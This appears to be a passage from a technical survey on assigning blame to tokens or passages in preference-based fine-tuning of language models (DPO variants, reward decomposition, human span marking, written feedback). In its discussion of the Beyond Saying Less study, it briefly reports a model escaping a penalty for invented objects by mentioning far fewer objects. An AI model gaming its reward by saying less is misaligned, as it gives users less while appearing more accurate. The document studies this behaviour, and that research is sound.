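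Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related problem, the squeezing effect. Penalizing a token lowers its raw score and raises the raw scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains most. Suppose the model has just written "under clause", the correct number is 7, and the rejected answer had 14. The table shows one training step, of size 1, applied directly to the raw scores.

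| Next token | Before | After a penalty on "14" |
|---|---|---|
| "12" (invented) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| "9" (invented) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| "7" (correct) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "14" (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected token had a probability of only 0.01, but the most likely token gained 0.09. Most of that gain came from the other two tokens, and the correct clause is now half as likely as before. Training on the tenant's complaint about one invented number has made the model more likely to produce a different invented number.

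The effect is strongest when the rejected text was already unlikely, which is common when a different model wrote it. It also helps explain why running DPO for too long on such text can make even the desired responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland address this by first training the model to imitate both responses, so that the rejected one is no longer so unlikely when DPO starts to penalize it.

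### When a blunt penalty is enough

Despite these results, training on rejections alone can improve a model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, solved mathematical problems. Their final answers were checked automatically, and training penalized every token of the wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones. Both models improved, and they often matched or beat models trained with standard methods that use both successes and failures.

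The gains held whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 256 attempts, only one of which had to succeed. Rewarding only the correct solutions improved the first attempt but made success less likely over many attempts, because the model's solutions became less varied.

Unlike the models in the squeezing example, these were penalized for text they had just written themselves, so the rejected tokens tended to be probable ones. Suppose the model gives "14" a probability of 0.80, "9" 0.15, "7" 0.04 and "12" 0.01, and "7" is correct. The same training step now lowers "14" to 0.74 and raises "9" to 0.20, "7" to 0.047 and "12" to 0.011. If the model then writes "9", the check fails again and training penalizes that too. The penalties stop once the model writes "7". Routine steps that already have probabilities near 1 hardly change, because their gradients are small.

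Penalizing the whole response can therefore work without anyone locating the fault, if the model already gives the right answer some probability and a reliable check keeps rejecting everything else. Most tenants can't provide such a check. The penalty also fails if the model can avoid it by leaving things out. For example, a tenant might be satisfied with a lease answer that has no citations, whereas a math solution without an answer is wrong.

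*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this escape in a 7-billion-parameter model that describes images. Such models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. The researchers recorded which of 160 kinds of object were present in each of 5,000 images, had the model describe the images, and trained it on the results. When they penalized whole descriptions for invented objects, the share of mentioned objects that were invented dropped to 4%, but the model also mentioned far fewer of the objects that were there.

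In a separate test, the original model's detailed descriptions averaged 41.6 facts each. The average fell to 31.7 after training with GRPO, a standard method that scores each response against others to the same prompt, and to 24.3 after training with a variant called DAPO. Both trained models had become more accurate by saying less. Scoring whole descriptions on accuracy and coverage combined instead led the model to mention more real objects, but the share of invented ones rose to 17%.

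SCAPO gives each part of a sentence a separate reward. It penalizes a part that mentions an invented object, rewards a part that mentions a new real object, and slightly penalizes a part that mentions no objects. After training, the model kept about as many facts as the original and was more accurate. On the researchers' own labels, the share of invented objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and the share of real objects mentioned rose from 50.5% to 69.6%.

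SCAPO's labels identify the invented objects, so it doesn't have to infer which parts of a response are at fault. It also rewards new objects and penalizes empty phrases, which discourages the model from saying less, so locating the errors may explain only part of its gain. Not every method that judges whole responses makes models say less. In the same experiments, DPO slightly improved a combined score for accuracy and coverage, from 76.5 to 77.7 on one benchmark, while GRPO lowered it to 69.9.

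### Blame from a reward model

Labels for every phrase are expensive, and tenants don't supply them, so several research groups have tried to infer each token's share of the blame from verdicts on whole responses. One possible source of this token-level information is the reward model.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every token a share with the same sign as the total score, because the attention weights they use to divide the score are never negative. If the lease answer scores −1.0 and a fifth of the reward model's attention is on the notice period, the notice period receives −0.2 even though it is correct.

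*RED* can assign credit and blame within one response. It runs the reward model on every partial text, from the prompt alone to the finished response, and gives each token the change in score that it causes. If the score is 0 after the prompt, −0.5 after the praise, 0.5 after the notice period and −1.0 after the invented clause, the three passages receive −0.5, +1.0 and −1.5. If the score drops when the answer ends without mentioning the fee, the token that ends the answer receives the negative value, which is reasonable because the mistake was ending the answer too early.

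The method handles clashes between passages less well. If the tenant would have tolerated the praise next to a real citation, the score drops only when the second passage appears, so that clause gets all the blame, even though changing either passage would have fixed the problem. More fundamentally, the scores of partial responses may be unreliable, because the reward model learned from verdicts on complete responses and its training loss does not directly constrain its scores for partial ones.

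On Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot responses, *RED* did much better than the attention method. All the models started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the starting model:

| Training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Reward divided by attention | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| Reward divided by changes in score (*RED*) | 59.5% | 20.5% |

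*RED* attributes the poor result of the attention method to attention weights that don't reflect what really drives the reward model's score.

Neither way of dividing the reward changes which model is optimal, so any gain must come from how training reaches that model. Steadier training might help even if the division of blame is wrong. Chan and colleagues tested this by splitting the score evenly over all tokens, which adds no information about blame. In a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with a single reward at the end, 6.44 with the even split and 6.55 with attention weights. The even split produced 86% of the improvement that attention weights did.

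On another task, writing positive film reviews, the average was 7.21 with one final reward, 6.60 with the reward split evenly over the tokens, and 8.32 with the reward split by attention weights. The even split therefore did harm, and the attention weights clearly carried useful information. The benefit of spreading the reward seems to depend on length. When the researchers forced the model to write longer reviews, training with one final reward often collapsed, while every method that spread the reward over the tokens, including the even split, stayed stable.

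*RED* added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards, the model beat one trained with a single final reward. The method appears to work even when a good deal of the blame falls on the wrong tokens. That is useful in practice, but it also means that good results are weak evidence that the blame fell on the right ones.

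### Contrasting models and longer units

*TIS-DPO* (2025) weights each token by comparing the probabilities two models assign to it. In one version, developers train one model with DPO on the preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. If the first model assigns a token a much higher probability than the second does, the token probably belongs to good responses, so the penalty on it should be small. If the second model assigns it a much higher probability, the penalty should be large.

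However, both models learn from the same verdicts on whole responses. If flattery and invented citations always occur together in the rejected responses, the contrast will mark both, even if people objected to only one. Nguyen and colleagues make the related criticism that such methods only redistribute a whole-response signal over the tokens. Their own position-by-position comparison gives the next token less credit if the winning response was already ahead.

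Tokens may also be the wrong unit for assigning credit. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, point out that many tokens are fragments such as "Brit" or "cod", whose contribution depends on what follows. They start a new segment wherever the model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds a threshold, on the idea that the start of a phrase is harder to predict than the rest of it. Segments range from one token to about 20.

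A reward model then learns a score for each segment, though nobody labels the segments. It averages the segment scores to get a score for the whole response, and training adjusts the segment scores until the averages agree with people's choices. Reinforcement learning spreads each segment's score evenly over its tokens.

Averaging the segment scores assumes that a response is as good as its average segment, and this affects which segments are blamed for a rejection. Suppose a lease answer has two segments that each score 1.0, and the model adds a sentence about the termination fee that scores 0.7. The average falls to 0.9, so the reward model ranks the more complete answer lower, whereas a sum would rank it higher. Yin and colleagues chose the average after inspecting their data, and say that other datasets may need a different rule.

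### Agreement between gradients

GAW-PO starts from a different question. Instead of asking how much a rejected token contributed to the rejection, it estimates whether penalizing that token would make the chosen response harder to learn. Before training begins, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters to the starting model. They serve only to measure gradients, since measuring them for every token across all 7 billion parameters would cost too much.
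2. For each chosen response, compute the direction that would make it more likely. Divide each token's gradient by 2(1 − *p*), so that a few surprising tokens don't determine the result.
3. Average these directions over all the preference pairs, to represent what chosen responses have in common.
4. For each rejected token, compute the direction that would make it more likely. Measure how well this agrees with the direction of its own chosen response and with the average direction, and keep the larger of the two numbers as the token's score, *s*_t.
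5. Convert the scores into weights with the formula below, where *m* is the largest absolute score in the response.

$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{m}\right)$$

DPO then trains the whole model as usual, except that each rejected token counts *w*_t instead of 1. Chosen tokens keep their full weight.

If making "two months" more likely in the rejected answer would move the parameters in much the same direction as making the chosen answer more likely, the penalty on "two months" will be small. If making "14.3" more likely would move them in a conflicting direction, "14.3" keeps more of its penalty. The differences are modest because *s*_t/*m* lies between −1 and 1, which keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73. In the answer with 200 tokens, even perfect scores would raise the six faulty tokens' share of the weight only from 3% to about 8%. The method also weakens the whole rejection, since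 every rejected token loses at least a quarter of its penalty.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested GAW-PO on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with about 209,000 preference pairs. Across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and factual questions, GAW-PO averaged 41.99, 0.97 points above DPO and 0.65 above TIS-DPO, the next-best method. It had the highest score on eight benchmarks, but it scored lower than the starting model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

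The main comparison is weakened by DPO's learning rate (the size of each training step), which was only a fifth of GAW-PO's. A second experiment gave both methods the same rate and varied β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The two methods performed similarly at larger values of β, but their results differed clearly at 0.01 and below. At 0.002, the model trained with DPO lost almost all of its ability, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82, which was better than DPO's at any setting.

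The researchers tested whether this result came from GAW-PO penalizing the right tokens or from it penalizing all of them less. In one test, they gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, which is the average of GAW-PO's weights. In another, they used random weights.

| Weights on rejected tokens, with β = 0.002 | Average | Programming (HumanEval+) | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
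| From gradient agreement | 47.82 | 75.35 | 76.63 |
| Equal, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 | 76.71 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 76.61 |

Halving the penalty on every token prevented most of the collapse. Choosing which tokens to penalize added about two points on average and 13 on the programming benchmark, where a rejected program may be mostly correct. It made no difference on MATH, which is consistent with the finding that a uniform penalty can be enough for mathematics.

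In three published examples, the heavier weights mostly fall on visible errors. One prompt asked for only a list in a data format. The rejected response broke that instruction by starting with a code-block marker, and the marker received a large weight. The same marker received a small weight in another response, whose prompt contained no such instruction. The weight a token receives therefore depends on its context.

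But GAW-PO's weights measure conflict with the chosen response, not with the person's wishes. If the chosen lease answer corrects the clause and also leaves out the praise, the praise may conflict with it too, even if the tenant enjoyed it. GAW-PO also relies on the chosen response to correct omissions, because no weight on the rejected tokens can represent a missing sentence. If the chosen response mentions the termination fee, DPO makes that mention more likely.

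### Weights from training itself, and doubts about the label

GAW-PO fixes its weights before training. Se-DPO, by Zhao and colleagues, uses DPO's own split of the score and recomputes its weights at each step. In their theory, a token gets more weight if its probability has changed a lot since training began, and less if the reference model's prediction at that position was uncertain, since changes there are noisy. A small additional network learns how to combine the two signals. The first 4% of training steps use ordinary DPO, because no token's probability has changed at the outset.

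In a control experiment, the researchers computed the weights once after this initial phase and froze them. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.4 points higher with frozen weights than with DPO, so nearly all of Se-DPO's ten-point gain came from updating the weights. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a token's importance changes as the model learns. Another possibility is that the method reinforces its own earlier estimates, since a token whose probability has moved gets more weight and so moves further. That could concentrate training more heavily on some tokens without better identifying the ones people objected to.

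Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, consider a different culprit, the label. Their method ranks all the tokens in a batch of pairs by the probability that the model gives them. It then compares the chosen and rejected responses position by position. If the model finds the rejected token much more probable than the chosen one, the method treats this as a sign that the label may be wrong and reduces the weight:

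$$w_t = 1.5\, e^{-0.3\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

Here *F*_{l,t} and *F*_{w,t} are the ranks of the rejected and chosen tokens at position *t*, from 0 to 1. The weights therefore range from 1.11 to 2.02, so the most trusted position counts less than twice as much as the least trusted.

To test PORT, Zhu and colleagues reversed some labels. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, with 30% reversed, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PORT won 67.6% of comparisons, against 56.8% with DPO and 64.8% with the best rival method. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, raising the share of reversed labels from 20% to 40% lowered DPO's score by about six points and PORT's by about three.

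These results are good for a developer with unreliable raters, but they concern a different fault from the invented clause. In the theory behind PORT, each pair as a whole has some chance of being mislabeled, so that chance doesn't make one passage more suspect than another. The theory calls for lower weights where an error is likely and the token's gradient is large. The difference in ranks is a rough substitute, with a correlation of 0.45. The theory guarantees an improvement only under certain conditions, which fail near the start of training if every label is equally likely to be wrong. In that case, reducing the weights early on removes more good information than bad.

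Trusting the model over the rater can weaken correct feedback. Suppose the model habitually opens with praise and a tenant correctly rejects a response for that reason. The model assigns the praise a higher probability than a plain opening, so PORT reduces the weight of the rejection where the model's habit is strongest.

### Who made the judgements

Whether any of these methods recovers a person's reason also depends on whether a person made the judgement. Often, a program did.

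| Method | Source of the token weights | Who or what judged the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (Chan and colleagues) | The reward model's attention | People for summaries and dialogue, a classifier for film reviews |
| *RED* | Changes in the reward model's score | GPT-4 for Nectar, people for summaries and safety |
| GAW-PO | Agreement between gradients | Not stated |
| Se-DPO | Changes in the model during training | Two reward models |
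| PORT | Ranks of token probabilities | People for Anthropic's dataset, with some labels reversed |

GPT-4 ranked the responses in Nectar, although *RED* describes the dataset as labelled by people. For Se-DPO, each model wrote five responses to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Such a pair reflects only the features that raised or lowered the reward model's score, so there is no human reason to recover. Even where people judged the responses, the tests measured the trained models' rewards, win rates or benchmark scores, and didn't check whether the most heavily weighted tokens were the ones that people had objected to.

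The controls give mixed evidence on this question. Equal weights reproduced most of the gain in Chan and colleagues' dialogue task and prevented most of the collapse in the GAW-PO experiments, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from steadier training. The 13 extra points in programming show that choosing tokens can matter too. But anyone can verify the errors in a program, and a method can protect correct code without knowing anything about the person who rejected the response. The tenant disliked praise, which nothing in the text marks as a mistake. To test whether a method can find that kind of fault, researchers would have to ask people which passage they minded, keep their answers out of training, and compare those answers with the weights the method assigns.

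## Experiments in which people mark the faulty passage

Several research groups have asked people to mark the faulty passage and used the marks to train models. They did not use the marks to check whether an automatic method had found the same passage, but their experiments give some idea of how much a developer gains from knowing where the fault is.

### From translation errors to reasoning steps

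Some of the earliest work was on machine translation. In the user study *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), people either corrected a faulty translation or only marked its wrong words. Models trained on the marks improved about as much as models trained on the corrections, and marking took far less effort.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to long answers. Crowd workers read a question, some Wikipedia passages and a small language model's answer. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases and false or unverifiable statements, and noted what the answer had left out. The researchers trained three reward models on these annotations, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. For comparison, they had the same workers choose between whole answers and trained a single reward model on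 those choices.

The language model trained on marks made fewer errors of both marked kinds. Workers found its answers more complete than the other model's in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. The gap in overall quality was smaller, with workers preferring its answers in 30.5% of comparisons, the other model's in 24.5%, and neither in the rest. On 200 test questions that is 61 against 49, a difference that chance could easily produce. The marks also recorded the kind of error in each passage, so the gains may not come from location alone. The kind of error clearly mattered, because when the researchers left out the relevance model, the language model copied large parts of the source passages and its answers became 76% longer.

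In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the false segments in 1,400 responses about images, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Training on the results cut the share of responses with invented or misdescribed objects from 33.6% to 21.9%, a reduction of about a third. For errors of all kinds, the researchers also tested parts of the procedure separately:

| Training | Responses with at least one false detail |
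|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuning on short questions about images | 65.1% |
| The same, then DPO on original and corrected responses | 57.5% |
| The same, with corrected segments counting five times as much | 55.5% |

Half of the improvement came from training that used no corrections, and most of the rest came from ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs. Putting extra weight on the corrected segments added two percentage points, or three responses in a test of 146.

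In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) concluded that models can learn to reach correct answers from feedback on final answers alone, but need feedback on their steps, or a reward model that imitates it, to reason soundly. Reward models trained on human marks did only slightly better than those trained without them. The researchers had people find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions and trained one reward model on these marks. They trained another only on whether final answers were correct. Each reward model then helped choose among 96 solutions to a problem, all from the same language model. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the marks and 14.8% without them. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained faulty reasoning with the marks and 4.4% without them.

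The large gap came from how the language model itself was trained. Faulty reasoning appeared in 4.4% of solutions with correct final answers when the model had imitated solutions written by people, and in 12.4% when it had learned from final answers. The reward model trained on final answers also learned much of the credit assignment without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than computing the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

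Step labels did improve final answers in a larger study at OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, a reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution out of 100 for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. Because the two models were trained on different solutions, the researchers also compared both kinds of label on identical solutions, using a large reward model in place of human labelers. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data.

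Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels over outcome labels to easier credit assignment. Most attempted solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more failed adds little information. They think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of label because a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels, and the advantage appears only with more step labels.

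Programs now do much of this work. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a shift from human step labels to automatically constructed ones, and then to formal checking. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), for example, a logic solver checks each step of a proof.

Automatic labels are less dependable when the standard is a matter of opinion. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before it answers, and a stronger model audited the labels. Agreement between the two models was measured with κ (kappa), which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, but 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeler had to decide whether a thought added useful information.

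### One disliked passage at a time

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between marks and ordinary preference pairs, using a task on which opinions differ. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two responses to each question with access to the source document.

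Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in each response, ticked reasons for every highlight, and chose the better response. A pilot study produced the list of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy". The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked passages and 1,303 disliked ones. The highlights total about 115,000 words, an average of 79 each. A highlight that long could cover most of the lease answer, and only the ticked reasons would distinguish the praise from the invented clause.

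Llama then rewrote its own responses, as follows:

1. It received the response, one annotator's highlights and reasons, and the source document.
2. It revised the response to deal with the first disliked passage, changing nearby text if necessary.
3. It took the revised response and dealt with the next disliked passage, moving from left to right until none remained.
4. A program measured how much the text had changed at each step and rejected sequences that seemed to break these rules, which Llama then had to write again.

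So a response with five disliked passages produced a chain of six versions. The researchers built preference pairs from these chains in several ways and compared seven models by Elo score, a chess rating in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Training | Elo from people | Elo from a GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
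| Ordinary pairs: the better and worse of two responses | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits: the original and the version with one passage revised | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites: the original and the final version | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

According to these scores, people would prefer the model trained on all stepwise edits to the one trained on ordinary pairs 73% of the time. The human scores come from 263 comparisons over 40 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

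Marking passages took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds per pair of responses with highlighting, 9% more than the 419 seconds they spent when they only chose the better one. Wu and colleagues similarly found that workers needed about six minutes per question, whether they marked and corrected one answer or compared four. In both studies, people had to read long texts carefully before they could judge them. A tenant who clicks thumbs-down within a second or two hasn't done that reading, so highlighting would multiply the effort. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest letting users highlight passages instead of clicking thumbs-down, but they haven't tested it.

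### Located blame or better contrasts

None of the training methods in this experiment used the highlights directly. The highlights and reasons guided Llama's rewrites, and training then used ordinary preference pairs. The models' improvement therefore does not show that they learned where the faults were.

The score for full rewrites is the best evidence that locating each fault wasn't essential. In those pairs, the original and final versions differ in every passage the annotator disliked, almost five on average, and nothing in the pair separates one repair from another. Yet full rewrites came within 22 points of the best method, which would be expected to win 53% of comparisons against them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gain over ordinary pairs was therefore possible without separating the faults. Two responses written independently differ in many ways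 that nobody cares about, and each may be better in some respects. A rewrite keeps much of the original and is meant to improve what it changes, so the differences are more likely to be improvements.

A comparison of first edits with the reduced set of stepwise edits also suggests that the range of faults the pairs covered mattered more than how precisely each pair located one. Each set has 277 pairs, and each pair repairs a single passage, so both sets locate faults equally well. But people rated the model trained on first edits 95 points lower than the model trained on stepwise edits, and the GPT-4 judge rated it 167 points lower. First edits always concern the earliest disliked passage, whereas the stepwise set includes passages from throughout the responses, so a model trained only on first edits may learn little beyond how to write better openings.

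The rewrites might have helped even without the annotators. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test a model trained on rewrites that Llama made without seeing feedback, so it is unclear how much the highlights added. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made a similar comparison, but only of the revisions themselves. On hard prompts, one model fixed the problem in 48.5% of its revisions without feedback and 54.7% with it. If Llama is similar, much of the improvement in its rewrites came from having a second try. But Llama is a fairly small model, and in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' other tests, the smaller model depended more on feedback.

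Every model trained on edits had also first been trained to imitate the final rewrites, while the baseline, trained on ordinary pairs, had not. A model trained only to imitate the rewrites scored 1377, no better than the starting model's 1383. Imitation may still have helped prepare the models for preference training, which works better on responses to which the model already assigns fairly high probability.

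The loss function also differed between kinds of pair, because the researchers tried four for each kind and kept the best. DPO worked best for ordinary pairs, and a variant called APO-down worked best for all the others. With stepwise edits, DPO sometimes broke down completely, probably because nearly identical pairs are prone to likelihood displacement. CH-Wang and colleagues raise another possibility, that the intermediate versions aren't always improvements. If Llama replaces clause 14.3 with the correct clause but leaves a later sentence that refers to 14.3, the new version contradicts itself until a later step repairs it, yet it is still labelled "chosen" in training.

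Better evidence for the value of location comes from translation. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) used about 59,000 machine translations in which professional translators had marked each error and its severity. Their method raises the probability of the text before the first error, lowers the probability of marked passages, and ignores the unmarked text after the first error, because a model that avoids the error would never have to continue from it. The penalty on a marked passage is

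$$-|w| \log\Big(1 - \prod_{t} p_t\Big)$$

Here *p*_t is the probability of each token in the passage, and *w* is the severity, which is 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones.

The product matters because even a correct mark can cover tokens that did not cause the error. Suppose a translator marks "disguise" as a minor error, and the model builds that word from "dis", with a probability of 0.30, and "guise", with a probability of 0.99 after "dis". Penalizing the tokens separately would lower the raw score of "guise" by 0.99 and the raw score of "dis" by only 0.30, although "guise" is the natural way to finish the word. The formula above lowers the scores by 0.004 for "guise" and 0.30 for "dis", so nearly all of the penalty falls on the choice that led to the error.

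Zhang and colleagues compared this method with DPO, which ranked the same translations by their total error scores, and with a version of their own method that penalized a whole translation if it contained any error. The method that used the marks clearly beat both on English to German, and no method did significantly better on Chinese to English. All of them learned from the same translations and human judgements, so knowing where the errors were seems to have helped. The evidence is limited because automatic metrics did the scoring, one of them trained on some of the same human marks, and the translation model had only 602 million parameters. The most important limit is that professional translators share a standard of correctness, while tenants with different feelings about flattery do not.

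CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether their procedure would improve today's leading models. No one seems to have repeated the experiment in 2026, on a larger model or on the same one.

### Disagreement over where the fault is

To measure agreement, CH-Wang and colleagues had all the annotators judge the same 100 items. The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (κ = 0.47), but their agreement on the exact passages and the reasons was negligible.

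The researchers regard this variation as information about the range of human preferences, not as a sign that the marks are arbitrary. Nobody had asked the annotators to find every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still have objected to it if asked.

Studies of translation partly support this reading. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several marking procedures. One procedure caught 90% of the errors found with another, which caught only 21% of the errors found with the first. This suggests that annotators miss or leave out errors more than they contradict each other. But even people who are looking for errors disagree about where the errors are. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the passages people marked in separate rounds overlapped by at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

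The claim that people would endorse each other's marks is harder to test, because showing them the marks influences their answer. In an experiment described in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed earlier marks on translations, including some marks that the researchers had planted where no human had found an error. The raters usually deleted or changed the planted marks, but kept more than the researchers expected. Reviewing earlier marks also raised agreement between separate groups of raters. People evidently recognize real errors that they would have missed, but they also accept some false ones.

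People agree more easily about errors when they judge larger units of text. Wu and colleagues' workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended. But they agreed on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. The researchers therefore trained their reward models on those units instead of the exact passages the workers highlighted.

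Credit assignment depends less on whether people mark the same passage than on whether each person's mark shows what they objected to. If one tenant highlights the praise and another highlights the clause, both may be right about their own objections. Agreement can't show whether a mark is accurate, and neither can sincerity, since people sometimes give sincere reasons for choices they never made. A better test would be to repair only the highlighted passage and ask the same person to judge the response again.

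### Marking something that isn't there

A highlight suits a local fault such as the opening praise, though people may mark less than needs to change. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had a model rewrite 60 offensive texts twice, once changing only the passages that people had marked as harmful and once rewriting freely. Among 31 judges, the free rewrite was the most popular choice for 39 texts and the narrow edit for 15. Those who preferred the free rewrite most often complained that the narrow edit was still harmful, which suggests that the marked words were only the most visible part of an offensive message. Park's two instructions differed both in whether the model saw the marks and in how much it could change, and the study trained no models. CH-Wang and colleagues reduced the risk from incomplete marking by allowing Llama to edit beyond the highlight.

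The other three kinds of fault need more than a highlight:

| Fault in the lease answer | What the tenant could mark |
|---|---|
| Contextual: clause 14.3 doesn't exist in this lease | The citation, with a pointer to the lease |
| Relational: the praise would be tolerable next to a real citation | Both passages, with a note that they clash |
| Missing: the fee for early termination | The sentence in the lease that the answer should have used |

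Wu and colleagues' annotation form came close to offering all three. Workers who marked a factual contradiction had to identify the source sentence that proved it. Workers who marked a repetition had to enter the earlier text it repeated, so the form recorded one simple kind of relational fault. For missing information, workers marked sentences in the source passages, and they judged 75% of the answers incomplete.

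CH-Wang and colleagues' form has no separate way to mark an omission. The tenant could highlight the sentence about the notice period, tick "It feels generic or incomplete" and add a comment about the fee. That would work in their procedure because Llama has both the comment and the lease, so it can add the missing sentence. The same highlight would fail with a method that directly penalizes highlighted tokens, such as the one for translation, because the method would penalize the correct notice period.

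Marking the right place in the lease doesn't identify which part of the answer training should change. Wu and colleagues converted their workers' corrections into comparisons between whole answers and trained the reward model for completeness on those comparisons. During reinforcement learning, that model gave each answer one score, at the end. If the tenant marked the exact sentence about the termination fee, the language model would still receive only a lower score for the whole answer.

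## Experiments with separate ratings and stated reasons

Highlighting shows where a fault is. A developer can instead have people rate each response on several attributes, such as correctness and tone, to learn what kind of fault it has. Because each rating applies to the whole response, a rater can give the lease answer a low score for completeness even though the missing sentence can't be highlighted.

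### Four ratings and their weights

Suppose a rater scores two answers to the tenant's question from 0 to 4. The first is the lease answer, which the rater finds friendly and pleasantly short. The second cites the right clause and mentions the termination fee, but it is long and reads like a contract.

| Attribute | Lease answer | Longer answer | Equal weights | Weights that favour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
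| Correctness | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Completeness | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Tone | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Length | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Training usually needs one score per response, so the developer multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the lease answer wins 2.75 to 2.50. With the other weights, it loses 2.4 to 3.1. Choosing equal weights is still a judgment that brevity matters as much as correctness.

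The developer could also ask which answer is better overall and work out the weights from that. If the rater prefers the longer answer, the weights must satisfy

$$2w_{\text{correctness}} + 2w_{\text{completeness}} > 2w_{\text{tone}} + 3w_{\text{length}}$$

Many different weights on a response's attributes can fit the same preference. More comparisons would narrow the range, but if two attributes always rise and fall together, their separate weights stay unknown. A weighted sum also can't describe a tenant who tolerates praise next to a real citation but not next to a fake one, because the effect of the praise on the tenant's rating depends on the citation.

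### From scores to written feedback

In 2024 Nvidia released HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. A later version contained 9,125 preferences between pairs of responses. In *HelpSteer3*, the same team (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low score for correctness may not show where the mistake is, especially in a response of several thousand words.

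HelpSteer3 asked annotators to write two to ten sentences about each response, starting with an overall verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". More than 7,000 annotators commented on about 82,000 responses, with three to five annotators per response. A separate group edited about 14,000 of those responses to follow the comments. Wang and colleagues prefer three comments to one because people who agree on how helpful a response is may still want different things improved, and a single verdict would hide those differences.

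They discarded comments whose overall verdict was far from the others, because early inspection suggested that these were usually mistaken. This removes careless work, but it would also remove a comment from the one annotator in five who can't stand flattery, if their verdict was much harsher than the rest.

Early in the project, some of the stated reasons never shaped the edits, because editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought was wrong. Those edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. Deleting text is easier than writing it, so an editor who chooses what to change may well cut the praise and never add the missing fee.

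The team trained one model to write comments and another to revise responses using those comments. With many drafts, comments and revisions per question, the system scored 92.7 on the Arena Hard benchmark in March 2025, slightly above the best models it was compared with. This shows that written feedback can be used on open-ended questions. But the extra drafts also helped, so the score doesn't measure how much the reasons added beyond a verdict alone.

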